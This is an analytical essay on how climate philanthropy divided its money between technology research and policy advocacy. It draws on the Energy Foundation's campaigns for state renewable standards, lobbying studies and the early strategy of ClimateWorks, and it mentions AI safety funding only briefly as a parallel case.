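# How climate philanthropy divided its money between technology development and policy advocacy, and what AI safety funders can learn from it

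## What climate donors can pay for, and how the choices differ

Climate philanthropy is giving by foundations and individuals to limit climate change or to help people live with it. Most of the money goes to mitigation, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Donors have paid for laboratories, start-up companies, policy research, lawsuits, lobbying and public campaigns, and since the early 1990s they have disagreed about which of these does most per dollar. Some prefer to fund better technology, while others prefer to fund advocacy for laws that require or subsidise the use of existing technology, or for government spending on research. Funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, face a similar choice between technical research and work on laws and institutions.

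The economic case for acting on climate change rests on two market failures. First, a power company pays for its labour and steel but not for the damage its emissions do to other people, so it emits more than it would if it bore the full cost. Second, a firm that develops a new clean technology pays the whole cost of developing it, while rivals pick up the knowledge and customers keep much of the value. Firms therefore do less research than would be best for society, and less still where polluting is free and few customers will pay to avoid it.

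Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004), in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, concluded from this that markets underprovide clean technology for two reasons, and that governments need policies aimed at both. They argued that the most important single element would typically be a price on emissions, through a tax or through cap and trade (a legal limit on total emissions, with permits that firms can buy and sell), and that technology policy could become expensive if a government used it as a substitute. A column in Grist, an environmental magazine, cites modelling studies in which a carbon price combined with research support costs less than either alone. This is all advice to governments, and it doesn't settle where a donor's next million dollars would do the most good.

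### Two questions inside one

"Technology or policy" can refer to what a donor pays for or to what the donor wants to change. A donor can fund technology development directly, by paying for research, prototypes, demonstration plants or companies. A donor can also fund policy advocacy, which means analysis, lobbying, litigation and campaigns intended to change what governments do. Either kind of spending can be intended to improve the available technology or to change the rules for using it.

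*Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) lists the Doerr family's $1 billion gift to Stanford University among the large recent commitments. The gift pays for climate research meant to produce better knowledge and technology. Donors to the clean energy programme of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also want better technology, but they pay for innovation advocacy, in this case reports and testimony in favour of larger federal research budgets. The Energy Foundation, a US grantmaker founded in 1991, paid for advocacy with a different aim. Its grantees pressed American states to adopt renewable portfolio standards, laws that require electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from renewable sources.

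Donors can also pay for hardware to help change rules. The Environmental Defense Fund, a US advocacy group, used donated money to build MethaneSAT, a satellite launched in 2024 to measure methane leaking from oil and gas fields. The group wanted regulators and companies to act on the measurements, but it lost contact with the satellite the following year. This approach therefore carries engineering risk as well as political risk.

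On this classification, someone who argues for "innovation rather than policy" may be recommending that donors pay lobbyists. An innovation advocate has the same goal as the Stanford donor, but uses the same method as the campaigner for renewable standards and can fail in most of the same ways, because both need a legislature to act.

The two goals also overlap. Deployment policy, meaning laws that increase the use of existing technology, can improve the technology itself, because production costs tend to fall as manufacturers gain experience. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins call this learning-by-doing. For example, according to *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026), an annual review by the International Energy Agency, governments paid for the early research on lithium-ion batteries in the 1970s, the British government funded the first patent in 1981, and policy then supported the markets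 that drove further improvement.

### Small sums beside large ones

Climate donors have little money relative to the size of the system they want to change. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) puts total giving to climate mitigation in 2024 at $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) puts the part that ClimateWorks can track through foundations at $6 billion. The IEA estimates that governments spent $55 billion on energy research and development in 2025. Companies spent $160 billion in 2024, and venture capital firms invested $27 billion in energy start-ups in 2025.

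Investment in clean energy is roughly ten times larger still. The usual figure for 2025, $2.2 trillion, was a forecast in the IEA's *World Energy Investment* (2025) and covers grids, storage, nuclear power and efficiency as well as renewables. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) gives $2.2 trillion for 2026, after growth of 4 to 7 percent depending on the region, so the 2025 total was probably nearer $2.1 trillion. On either figure, the world invests about as much in clean energy each day as foundations give to mitigation each year.

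If foundations gave all of that $6 billion to laboratories, they would add about 11 percent to what the world's governments spend on energy research, and less than 3 percent to what governments and companies spend together. This is why donors are drawn to leverage, meaning the public or private money, or the emission cuts, that they expect one donated dollar to bring about. Esmaeili and colleagues urge donors to "catalyze" public and private investment and so unlock trillions of dollars. They write for ClimateWorks, which collects money from other foundations and passes it on to grantees, so they have an interest in donors believing this.

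Donors want leverage because their budgets are small compared with public budgets. They may not get it, because they are also small compared with the other parties trying to influence those budgets. Advocacy also isn't the only way to get leverage. The IEA reports that governments funded nearly all the early work on next-generation geothermal power from the 1970s to the 2010s, when private investors stayed away, and that large private investments are now starting to follow. A gift to a laboratory in another field that private investors avoid might also attract far more money than the gift itself.

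### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a donor can either fund $1 million of laboratory research or spend the same amount on advocacy that has a probability *p* of adding $500 million to a public research budget. The expected gain from advocacy is *p* × $500 million, which equals $1 million when *p* is 1/500, or 0.2 percent. Advocacy has the higher expected gain if *p* is above that, which hardly seems a high bar.

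The bar rises once the donor asks how much of the $500 million the campaign really added. Let *a* be the share of such victories that would have come without the grant, *s* the share of the money that is spent before a later government cuts it, and *v* the value of a public research dollar compared with a dollar at the laboratory. Then:

break-even *p* = $1 million ÷ [$500 million × (1 − *a*) × *s* × *v*]

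| Assumption | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|
| All the money is new, lasts and is as useful as the laboratory's | 0.2% |
| A new government cancels a five-year programme after two years (*s* = 0.4) | 0.5% |
| Four victories in five would have come anyway (*a* = 0.8) | 1% |
| Both of these | 2.5% |
| Both, and a public dollar does half as much good (*v* = 0.5) | 5% |

If the increase was certain to happen anyway, no value of *p* is high enough. A donor can also go wrong by confusing the chance of victory with the chance of making a difference. For example, if a campaign has a one-in-ten chance of winning, but 98 of every 100 such victories would have come without it, it only just breaks even. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant, and the formula is only as accurate as the donor's estimate of that impact.

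Public funding can be reversed, as in 2025, when the IEA records that the US federal energy research budget fell 8 percent and some money already budgeted was paused or cancelled. But *v* could be well above 1 for a public programme that takes on work no private donor could afford. The IEA cites evaluations of several long-running US programmes whose benefits were at least three times their costs, and some individual programmes returned hundreds of dollars per dollar spent. However, those figures compare public research with no research, and the donor here is comparing it with research at a different laboratory.

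For US energy law, the most detailed estimate of a realistic *p* is discouraging. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, followed 538 energy proposals through the Congress of 2007 and 2008 and fitted a model in which coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable lobbies each choose how much to spend. Congress enacted 45 of the proposals, or 8.4 percent. In the model, a lone supporter who spends $3 million and faces no opposition raises a proposal's chances by at most 0.05 percentage points. By the same equation, $1 million adds about 0.036 points, less than a fifth of the 0.2 required in the illustration.

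In this model, returns fall steeply as spending rises. For a policy worth $500 million to a lobby, spending beyond roughly $90,000 no longer pays for itself. This helps explain why Kang also estimates average returns of 137 to 152 percent for the energy industry. The lobbies spent modest amounts per proposal, and the average proposal was worth more than $500 million to each of them.

A donor shouldn't simply plug Kang's number into the formula, because the study leaves out appropriations bills, where Congress sets research budgets, and doesn't model environmental groups as players. It also takes the list of proposals as given, so it doesn't count the work of getting an idea onto the agenda, and donors pay for a good deal of that work.

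emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that lobbying reduced the chance that the Waxman–Markey bill, a national cap-and-trade proposal of 2009, would pass by 13 percentage points, at an expected social cost of $60 billion. The 13-point drop is more than thirty times the largest effect Kang estimated for any proposal, but it covers everyone who lobbied on a very prominent bill.

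The two studies do agree that opponents got more for their money than supporters. In Kang's model, spending $3 million against a proposal that was otherwise certain to pass cuts its chances by about 1.2 percentage points. A proposal must survive every stage of a long process, so opponents need to win at only one. Kang warns that this asymmetry can disappear under a different form of the model. If the asymmetry holds, a donor may get more from blocking a bad bill than from promoting a good one.

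### Why credit is hard to assign

Even if the campaign goes ahead and the budget rises, the donor still has to work out whether the grant helped cause the increase.

Many other parties were also trying to influence policy. In the two years that Kang studied, 559 energy firms and trade associations reported about $608 million of lobbying, and both supporters and opponents lobbied on 167 of the 538 proposals. Nearly 14 percent of the proposals lobbied by both sides became law, while none of the 78 that drew no lobbying did. This gap probably arises because lobbyists focus on bills that already have a chance. Using a model that tries to allow for this, Kang estimates that their spending had an average effect of 0.05 percentage points on a proposal's chance of becoming law.

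A provision can also become law through a different bill from the one its advocates supported. One energy bill in Kang's data would have extended a tax credit for solar power. The bill failed, but Congress then put the solar provision into the rescue package for the financial industry. A group that had campaigned for the energy bill could count the result as a defeat or a victory, depending on which bill it looked at.

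Advocacy grants are also hard to evaluate because the victories they produce are rare. If a $1 million grant adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, a donor who makes 500 such grants should expect one extra victory, and won't know which grant produced it. To tell a success rate of 8.6 percent from one of 8.4 percent with conventional statistical confidence, a researcher would need roughly 300,000 proposals with the campaign and as many without it. Kang had only 538 from a whole Congress. Donors may therefore be unable to tell from the record whether an advocacy grant was an excellent bet or a worthless one.

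Funders often rely on what grantees tell them instead of measuring results. Grantees need the next grant, so they have a reason to claim a share of any success. If five groups each report that they won the $500 million, their reports will add up to $2.5 billion. Funders are also tempted to claim credit. Esmaeili and colleagues describe three large donor pledges and write that "these efforts have led to climate progress". They list a United Nations pact and a European nature restoration law among the results, but don't trace either to a grant. "Efforts" may be meant to include the work of governments, but a gift for research at Stanford is unlikely to have led to a European law.

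Case studies can do better when researchers use dated documents, interview opponents as well as allies, and seriously try to work out what would have happened otherwise, but the conclusion is still a judgement. Donors to technology development also can't be sure their money made the difference, since another funder might have paid for the same experiment, but a laboratory can at least show them whether the device works.

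### What US law allows

American tax law also shapes the choice, because it restricts lobbying by private foundations much more than lobbying by public charities. A public charity, which typically draws its money from many sources, may lobby as long as this remains a limited part of its work. A private foundation, which is typically funded by one family or company, must pay an excise tax on any money it spends on lobbying, whether it approaches legislators directly or urges the public to do so. The tax does not apply to nonpartisan analysis, study and research, which is one reason so much foundation-funded advocacy takes the form of reports.

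Foundations may still support charities that lobby. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation that makes an unrestricted grant to such a charity owes no tax even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying, as long as the foundation did not earmark it for lobbying. The IRS's *Specific project grants* limits a foundation's grant for a particular project to the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a $1 million project includes $300,000 of lobbying, a foundation can give up to $700,000. These rules make the attribution problem worse, because a foundation that must not earmark money for lobbying will rarely have a record of which lobbying its money paid for.

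When a foundation makes a grant to an organisation that isn't a public charity, such as a company, it must investigate the recipient beforehand, sign a written agreement with set terms, obtain reports on the spending and give details to the IRS. Many foundations, especially those without professional staff, hesitate to take on this paperwork, according to *Proactive Grantmaking Can Reach Beyond the Public Charity Grantee* (2017), a guide by the law firm Adler & Colvin.

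A foundation can buy part of a clean energy company in two ways. It can invest from its endowment, but the law penalises investments that put its charitable purposes at risk and generally limits the foundation and its insiders together to 20 percent of a company's voting stock. Or it can make a programme-related investment, which must be primarily charitable and cannot have profit as a significant purpose. These investments count towards the 5 percent of assets that a foundation must pay out each year, and they are exempt from the 20 percent limit. Wealthy donors who want to avoid both sets of restrictions can give up the tax deduction and work through an ordinary company, which can invest and lobby freely.

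## The Energy Foundation and clean energy standards in American states and China, 1991 to 2007

In 1991 three large American foundations, Rockefeller, MacArthur and the Pew Charitable Trusts, set up the Energy Foundation to handle part of their giving on energy. It was a regranting organisation: it collected money from several foundations and decided which groups received it. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, calls it the main instrument by which a network of influential donors defined a common set of climate policies and technologies.

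Accounts of the starting budget differ. The Rockefeller Foundation puts the founders' commitment at $100 million over ten years, while the MacArthur Foundation says it invested $50 million, with matching grants from the other two founders. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Energy Foundation*, a critical profile from an association of donors, gives a combined pledge of only $20 million in 1991, which may have been a first instalment. Eric Heitz, who later ran the Energy Foundation, recalled on its website that the founders had asked him, Tom Strand and Hal Harvey, all recent Stanford graduates, to design it. Heitz was 28 at the time, and Harvey became the first chief executive.

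Nisbet notes that by pooling their money, the founders avoided duplicating each other's grants, and that a campaign group could apply to one funder instead of pitching to several. Pooling also let a single staff pay several groups to carry out different parts of one plan. Nisbet treats the foundation as an early case of strategic philanthropy, in which the funder chooses the goal and the plan, selects grantees to carry it out and supervises them closely.

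### How the grants worked

States make much of the electricity law in the United States. In each state, the legislature sets the rules, and a small public utility commission applies them in overseeing power companies and their prices. The founders therefore based the new organisation in California instead of Washington and looked for groups that could build relationships in state capitals. Kang's discouraging estimates for lobbying in Congress may not apply to utility commissions, whose hearings few people follow.

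The timing also helped, because in the 1990s many states were considering electricity restructuring, which meant opening power companies' local monopolies to competition. Restructuring had little to do with the climate, but it required legislators to rewrite the rules for the whole industry, so advocates of wind and solar power could ask for something in return for their support.

The foundation's grantees didn't yet know which policies to ask for. *How Can Foundations Change Public Policy?* (Stokes, 2017) describes how the foundation regularly brought them together in a "utility advocates network" to argue about the options. The network included regional groups that could work on particular states and national groups whose technical expertise all the others could use. In California, some members wanted a charge on electricity bills to pay for new technology, others thought customers would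 buy clean power if companies simply offered it, and a third camp preferred the renewable portfolio standard. Alan Nogee of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group in the network, told Stokes that "none of us knew what policies would successfully catalyze renewable energy technologies".

Stokes, a political scientist, credits two features of the grants. The foundation supported the same groups for years, so they already knew the politicians and regulators when a chance came. It also funded two kinds of group in the same state: professional organisations that could negotiate the details of a bill, and grassroots organisations that could put some pressure on legislators to pass it.

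### From grant to law in Texas

Texas, an oil state with a Republican governor, was an unlikely place for this to work. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the foundation supported the Environmental Defense Fund there as the insider, whose staff knew the relevant politicians personally and helped shape the policy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, was the outsider. Its campaigners collected petitions at natural food stores and visited the offices of legislators whose votes they hoped to swing.

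Their opportunity was Senate Bill 7, the restructuring bill of 1999. Governor George W. Bush and other state leaders wanted retail competition, but the bill was controversial, so they needed a broad coalition. Early versions already contained a goal for renewable power. *A Look Behind the Texas Renewable Portfolio Standard* (Hurlbut, 2008) reports that this goal persuaded major environmental groups to support restructuring as a whole. When the bill reached the House floor in May, the House Research Organization's analysis, *Restructuring the electric utility industry* (1999), listed Jim Marston of the Environmental Defense Fund among the witnesses in favour.

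Bush signed a law that required 400 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2003 and 2,000 megawatts by 2009. The 2009 goal was small compared with the 76,000 megawatts of power plants that Texas already had, but it was more than all the wind power then operating in California, the leading wind state. To get the bill passed, its sponsors exempted city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives, which accounted for about 23 percent of the state's electricity use. Developers built so fast that by early 2005 Texas was on course to meet the 2009 goal four years early, and the legislature raised the goal to 5,000 megawatts by 2015.

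Stokes concludes that the environmental provisions would have failed without the foundation's long-term support for both groups. She used process tracing, which involves reconstructing events from interviews and archives and testing rival explanations against them. Her conclusion amounts to setting *a* in the earlier formula, the share of victories that would have come anyway, at zero for Texas.

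Hurlbut, who led the utility commission's staff work on several of the standard's rules, puts more weight on other causes. Before the 1999 session, Texas utilities ran deliberative polls, in which a sample of customers learned about an issue and discussed it before giving their views. The customers strongly supported renewable power and seemed willing to pay slightly more for it, and the politicians negotiating the bill took the results very seriously. Hurlbut also thinks the standard would very likely not have passed as a separate bill.

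The two accounts are partly compatible. Politicians who want environmentalists on their side need environmental groups to bargain with, and the grants had kept such groups working in Texas for years. But the utilities ran the polls, and Bush wanted restructuring for his own reasons. Some goal for renewable power might well have survived without the foundation, though perhaps a smaller or less enforceable one, so an *a* of zero looks too low.

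### The spread to 29 states

Iowa had adopted a clean energy standard in 1983, before the network existed, and a few other states had small targets in the early 1990s. But Stokes found that the standards began to spread only after the foundation's grantees had worked on them. Eventually 29 states and the District of Columbia adopted one.

Nisbet reports that the Energy Foundation claims credit for passing renewable energy mandates in dozens of states, launching a wind industry in the Midwest and starting a solar industry on the West Coast. Some less friendly sources agree about the mandates. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (2018) judges that climate philanthropy as a whole has failed, but credits the Energy Foundation with laying the groundwork for the mandates in 29 states. Philanthropy Roundtable, which dislikes the standards, says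 the foundation was influential in about three dozen states. Critics have little reason to flatter the foundation, though they may want to exaggerate its power.

None of these sources tests what would have happened without the grants, and Stokes's test covers only Texas. States that passed laws later could copy one that already worked elsewhere, so a grant in the twentieth state may have changed much less than a grant in the fifth. But if the early grants produced the example that other states copied, those grants deserve some credit for laws in states where the foundation spent nothing.

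Pew tried to evaluate its own grants for electricity reform. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Environmental Progress in the Electric Sector* (2004) explains that its evaluation unit reviewed the work of 1991 to 1998, then assessed 1999 to 2002 together with staff of the environment programme. Grantees had compiled most of the results from public sources, and the evaluators spot-checked some of them. This is a reasonable way to confirm that a state passed a law, but it can't show who caused the law to pass. In the assessment of 1999 to 2002, the programme staff were also helping to judge their own work.

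### What the standards built and what they cost

The laws helped the climate only if they changed what companies built. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, tracks this in regular status reports. The latest, *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards* (Barbose, 2026), uses two rough measures. Both also cover the broader clean electricity standards that some states have added, which typically count nuclear power as well.

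The first measure compares the growth in renewable power with the minimum growth the laws required. Between 2000 and 2025, annual generation from renewables other than hydropower rose by 836 terawatt-hours, and the laws required 332 of these, or 40 percent. The second measure counts new capacity that supplied companies under a legal obligation, or that could have counted towards such an obligation. The total is about 167 gigawatts, or 44 percent of all renewable capacity added since 2000, and Barbose treats it as an upper bound.

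Barbose says that neither figure is an estimate of cause and effect. Federal tax credits and falling costs also encouraged development, so developers would have built some of these projects anyway. The figures could also be too low, because the early projects may have helped establish an industry that later built projects where no law required them.

In earlier years, 60 to 70 percent of new renewable capacity was linked to the standards, but by 2025 the share was 34 percent, as voluntary purchases grew faster. In the Northeast, almost all recent additions serve the standards. Texas met its final target in 2008, and Barbose counts everything built there since as growth outside the standard. The foundation's best-documented victory is therefore in a state where the law directly accounts for little of the later growth, either because the law had already had its effect or because Texas wind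 would have been cheap anyway.

Greenstone and Nath (2021), in *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver Cost-Effective Carbon Abatement?*, tried to estimate the effects directly with a difference-in-differences design. They measured how prices and emissions changed in states that adopted a standard, then subtracted the change over the same period in states that had not. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the states alike, such as a national fall in gas prices, as long as the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the standards.

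Greenstone and Nath found that electricity prices were 11 percent higher seven years after a state passed a standard. An early version of their paper, posted by the University of Chicago, gives the increase as 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour after seven years and 2 cents, or 17 percent, after twelve. They compared these increases with the required renewable share, which rose by only 1.8 percentage points after seven years and 4.2 points after twelve.

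*Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver Cost-Effective Carbon Abatement?* gives nearly the same price estimate in each draft, but its emissions estimate varies. In the November 2021 draft, carbon emissions are 10 to 25 percent lower after seven years, at a cost of $60 to $300 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. Another version gives 11 to 24 percent and $80 to $210. The abstract on Greenstone's website gives 8 to 17 percent and $86 to $211, and warns that the emissions figures, unlike the price figures, depend on how the authors set up the model.

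There is some reason to doubt the larger emission cuts. If fossil fuel plants supply 70 percent of a state's electricity, replacing 1.8 percentage points of the total reduces their output by less than 3 percent. A fall in emissions of 8 percent or more would need some further cause. Companies may have built more than the law required, or the states that adopted standards may also have been cutting emissions in other ways. If the second explanation is right, the standards avoided fewer tons than the study suggests, and each ton cost more.

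The price estimate is also higher than Berkeley Lab's. Barbose finds that complying with the standards costs about 5 percent of the average electricity bill, ranging from less than 1 percent in seven states to more than 10 percent in four others. This figure covers the supplier's extra cost of meeting its obligation, and Barbose calls it a partial accounting. A comparison of whole states can capture costs it misses, such as new power lines or the early closure of older plants, but it can also capture price increases unrelated to the standard.

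On either estimate, the donors' leverage was high, because customers paid most of the cost of these laws and the donors paid a tiny part. A donor who divides the tons of emissions avoided by the size of the grant will get a very large figure, but it leaves out nearly everything that society spent to avoid them.

The standards have lasted fairly well. Most have been in force for more than a decade, and of the 187 bills on renewable and clean electricity standards that legislators introduced from January 2025 to March 2026, only 16 became law, most of them with minor changes. But Arizona has repealed its standard, New Jersey froze its main target for 2026, and Barbose now counts 27 states with a standard, down from 29.

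### Whether the standards made clean power cheaper

If the standards made wind and solar power cheaper, buyers in other states and countries also gained, so the cost per ton overstates the standards' cost to society. Greenstone and Nath acknowledge in their 2021 abstract that they leave out any such future savings.

The website version adds suggestive evidence that each increment of required clean power became cheaper after 2010, as the technology improved. This evidence doesn't show that the standards caused the improvement.

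The standards still probably led to some learning-by-doing, since they were linked to most new American renewable capacity when the industry was young. But turbine and panel makers sold to the whole world. Hurlbut notes that by 2008 Texas had installed more wind power than any country except Germany, Spain and India. That is impressive for one state, but it also shows how much experience manufacturers were gaining elsewhere. The American standards probably brought costs down somewhat, but we can't tell from these studies by how much.

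### The China programme

The foundation took its approach to China in 1999, with support from the Hewlett and Packard foundations, according to Zippia's *Energy Foundation company history timeline*. The MacArthur Foundation describes the work there as education and analysis to promote policies that build markets for clean energy technology. The Energy Foundation could not simply repeat the Texas method in China, because Chinese lawmakers don't face competitive elections and a petition at a food store would have had little force. That left the insider work, in which experts help officials write rules that the government has already decided it wants.

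That makes the foundation's contribution harder to judge. A technical adviser may make a standard stricter or get it finished sooner, but the government might have passed something similar with its own experts. Most of the credit comes from people close to the programme. Heitz wrote that the founders' idea had spread from the United States to China, and *Hal Harvey*, a profile by Energy Innovation, the policy firm Harvey founded, says he helped establish the Chinese organisation. Neither statement shows whether a Chinese standard would have been weaker or later without the grants. China's economy was so large and growing so fast that even a small effect on its standards could have been worth more than several American state laws, but that potential is not evidence that the grants succeeded.

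### Did the foundation narrow the movement?

Mark Dowie, an investigative journalist who has written a history of American foundations, thought the pooling did harm. In Nisbet's summary, Dowie accused the foundation of a "one track" approach. Several donors with their own ideas and grantees had handed their decisions to one staff, which favoured policies that business could accept. Critics said that in the debates on restructuring, the foundation pushed aside consumer groups and their worries about fairness, and went along with what industry wanted. Grantees who questioned the plan were allegedly "kept on a short lease" by warnings that they could lose their funding.

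Others have made similar complaints about restructuring. Ken Ward, an environmental campaigner, wrote in Grist that the leading energy funders had supported a deregulation drive orchestrated by Enron, the energy trading company. Consumer Watchdog, a group that fought deregulation in California, says that Ralph Cavanagh of the Natural Resources Defense Council urged legislators in 1996 to support bonds that made customers pay for old investments the utilities could not recover in a competitive market, known as stranded costs. In 1998 the utilities spent about $45 million to defeat a ballot measure against the deal, with Cavanagh as a leading spokesman. Consumer Watchdog was a party to this fight, but its account does show how an environmental advocate involved in making policy could end up defending a deal that favored the utilities.

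Delfin and Tang (2007), in *Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency*, tested part of the charge against data. They mapped the environmental grants that selected California foundations, including the Energy Foundation, Hewlett and Packard, made in 2000, and measured how far the recipients depended on foundation money. They reported no consistent favouritism towards the famous national organisations, which should have received most of the money if the critics were right. The donors supported a variety of causes, and the amounts varied with the expertise and needs they saw in each group.

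The list of grants is good evidence against the claim that only large, moderate organisations got money, but much weaker evidence against the "short lease". It shows who received money in one year, but not what a programme officer said on the telephone or what a grantee decided not to say in public. A foundation could support a hundred different groups and still expect all of them to adopt its position on restructuring.

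In Texas, at least one grantee felt free to oppose the bill that carried the renewable standard. Public Citizen testified against that bill, Senate Bill 7, in February 1999, according to the witness list that Hurlbut cites, while the Environmental Defense Fund later testified for it. Heitz also told Stokes that "we don't pretend we can tell grantees what to do", though most funders would say the same. The Texas evidence is slight, and it is quite possible that the foundation was tolerant there and heavy-handed in California, where the sums and the stakes were larger.

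Stokes and Dowie both want funders to give more to grassroots groups, and Stokes cites Dowie's estimate that 70 percent of foundation money for the environment goes to the 25 largest organisations. They disagree mainly about what the Energy Foundation did. Stokes holds it up as a model of how to fund both large organisations and grassroots groups.

The Energy Foundation was still attracting new donors in 2007, when the Doris Duke Charitable Foundation made a grant for work on building codes, appliance standards and power companies' incentives. Duke's president called the Energy Foundation "a proven model". Harvey had left in 2002 to run Hewlett's environment programme, where he would soon help plan a much larger effort. By then Dowie and other critics were warning that the Energy Foundation and its donors had built a movement of polite reformers who would be badly prepared to fight the fossil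 fuel industry over a national law.

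## ClimateWorks and the failed campaigns of 2009 and 2010

*Design to Win* (2007) examined how donors could do most to limit climate change. Six foundations sponsored the study, including Hewlett, Packard and the Energy Foundation, and California Environmental Associates, a San Francisco consultancy, wrote it. Hal Harvey and Eric Heitz, two of the Energy Foundation's designers, sat on the steering committee. The study became the plan for ClimateWorks, a new foundation with more than $1 billion behind it. ClimateWorks put much of its early effort into campaigns for a global treaty and an American cap-and-trade law, and both campaigns had failed by the summer of 2010.

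### What Design to Win recommended

The consultants started with the goal of limiting warming to 2 degrees Celsius. They calculated that by 2030 annual greenhouse gas emissions would have to be about 30 billion tons below projections, a cut of roughly half. After consulting more than 150 experts, they concluded that existing technology could cut about 25 of the 30 billion tons for less than $100 a ton. They didn't know how the world would cut the other 5 billion.

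They then used three filters to decide which cuts donors should work on. The first was lock-in. A coal plant runs for more than fifty years, so approving one commits a government to decades of emissions. Adding carbon capture equipment later costs far more than designing the plant for it. China was building the equivalent of two 500-megawatt coal plants a week. Inefficient buildings, cities laid out for cars and cleared rainforest posed the same problem, and the report recommended spending the next ten years preventing more of them.

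The second filter was cost. Some measures, such as better insulation, pay for themselves, but developers skip them because the occupants get the savings, so donors could push for building codes. For expensive measures, donors could press for policies that created a market. The consultants left out many measures of middling cost because they expected a carbon price to make them worthwhile without a donor's help. That part of the plan depended on governments adopting a carbon price.

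The third filter was location. Nearly half of the possible emissions cuts were in the United States, the European Union, China and India, so the consultants concentrated on those four, and on the Amazon, the Congo and Indonesia for forests. The measures that passed all three filters would cut emissions by about 11 billion tons a year across five sectors. The table shows the total for each sector, summed from California Environmental Associates' estimates for each strategy.

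| Area | Emissions avoided in 2030 (billion tons) | Donations needed ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.9 | 75–100 |
| Buildings | 2.3 | 120–140 |
| Forests | 2.0 | 10–20 |
| Industry | 1.8 | 130–150 |
| Transport | 1.6 | 100–130 |
| Climate policy across all sectors | not counted | 90–120 |
| Total | about 11 | 525–660 |

The proposed funding was not proportional to the emissions each field could avoid. Reducing car use would have received $40 million to $50 million a year to avoid 0.2 billion tons. By these figures, a dollar spent on forests would avoid about thirty times as much as a dollar spent on reducing car use. The consultants had asked experts how much more capacity each field needed, rather than where a dollar would cut emissions most.

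*Design to Win* found that donors were giving about $210 million a year to climate work, including about $177 million for strategies it recommended. It called for roughly $600 million more a year.

### Why it preferred policy, and what it left for research

Almost everything on the list was policy advocacy. The consultants cited a forecast that the world would invest $20 trillion in energy by 2030, and donors could hope to influence that money only through the rules investors face. A carbon price was the most important of these rules, but the consultants didn't think it would be enough. More than 30 percent of the necessary emissions cuts would cost more than the likely price, and others faced obstacles a price doesn't remove, such as the fact that some utilities earn less when their customers save energy. So the consultants also wanted efficiency standards, building codes and reform of utility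 regulation.

They expected these policies to lead to new technology. Standards and mandates would create markets, which would attract investment, and companies would innovate to win customers. The budget line for expanding funding and cooperation on key technologies was $10 million to $20 million a year, or 2 to 3 percent of the total, and it also covered advocacy for public research budgets. Yet the report listed patience, tolerance of risk and "spurring step-changes in technology" among philanthropy's strengths, and a donor with those strengths might well have chosen to fund research directly.

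Carbon capture, which separates carbon dioxide at a power plant and stores it underground, was the main exception. The consultants wanted $30 million to $40 million a year for it, and their strategies included helping to finance and build five to ten commercial-scale plants. They expected it to avoid 1.3 billion tons a year by 2030, compared with 0.9 billion for renewable power, though they warned that the renewables figure was conservative. By 2012 the price of solar panels had fallen 75 percent in three years, according to ClimateWorks Foundation's *2011 Annual Report*. Estimates based on 2007 costs could easily undervalue a technology whose price was about to fall sharply.

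California Environmental Associates cited the state renewable standards as evidence that advocacy worked. Donors had spent $23 million supporting campaigns in 23 states, and the resulting laws would avoid half a billion tons by 2030 and bring in about $150 billion of private investment, or $6,500 for each donated dollar. These figures came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had been part of the Energy Foundation's network of advocates. In a second example, California Environmental Associates claimed that efficiency standards and agreements in Chinese industry avoided 507 tons per donated dollar and half a billion tons in total, which implies that donors had spent only about $1 million. Both calculations attribute everything the policies achieved to the grants, which assumes that no state legislature or Chinese ministry would have acted without them.

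### The pledge and the Sudoku

Hewlett, Packard and the McKnight Foundation launched ClimateWorks in 2008, with Harvey as chief executive. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*, the three committed more than $1.1 billion. Hewlett's $500 million was the largest grant it had ever made. CEA, the consultancy that wrote the plan, also helped to set up ClimateWorks. The firm's web page *ClimateWorks Foundation* lists recruiting key staff and helping with the design among its services.

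According to *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020), a journalist's account of the first twelve years, the founders planned to spend the money over five years, which would have roughly doubled annual giving to cut emissions. That was only about a third of the extra money recommended in Design to Win. The grants probably went out more slowly than planned, since ClimateWorks Foundation's *Amplifying Climate Philanthropy* (2020) reports "over $1 billion" in grants for the whole period from 2008.

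ClimateWorks paid McKinsey, the management consultancy, nearly $45 million, mainly for a strategy to cut emissions as far as possible by 2030. This was about 4 percent of the founders' pledge, and nearly twice what donors had reportedly spent on the renewable standards in all 23 states. The strategy used a grid of six world regions and five sectors, with an estimate of how many tons of emissions ClimateWorks could cut in each square. Harvey sketched a simple version for the staff, which became known as the Sudoku. He told the New York Times, "We have the best data in the world on how to prevent climate change," and Hewlett repeated the remark.

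The version in ClimateWorks Foundation's report for 2011 has seven sectors and adds a row for the rest of the world. It shows possible cuts of 32.8 billion tons a year by 2030, including 21.6 billion in squares where ClimateWorks was working. China accounts for 9.6 billion and the United States for 3.6 billion.

These figures are technical potential, meaning what would happen if everyone adopted the available measures. The grid listed only the tons and left out the odds of getting a law passed, which can change how the squares rank. A square with 3 billion tons and a 1 percent chance of success is worth less than one with 0.2 billion tons and a 20 percent chance.

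The last column of the 2011 grid covered national and international climate policy, including caps on emissions, and it had plus signs instead of numbers. A cap would mostly cut tons already counted under power or industry, so omitting the numbers avoided counting those tons twice. Design to Win had also left its policy rows blank. The accounting was correct, but it left ClimateWorks with no figure to weigh against the cost of its two largest advocacy efforts.

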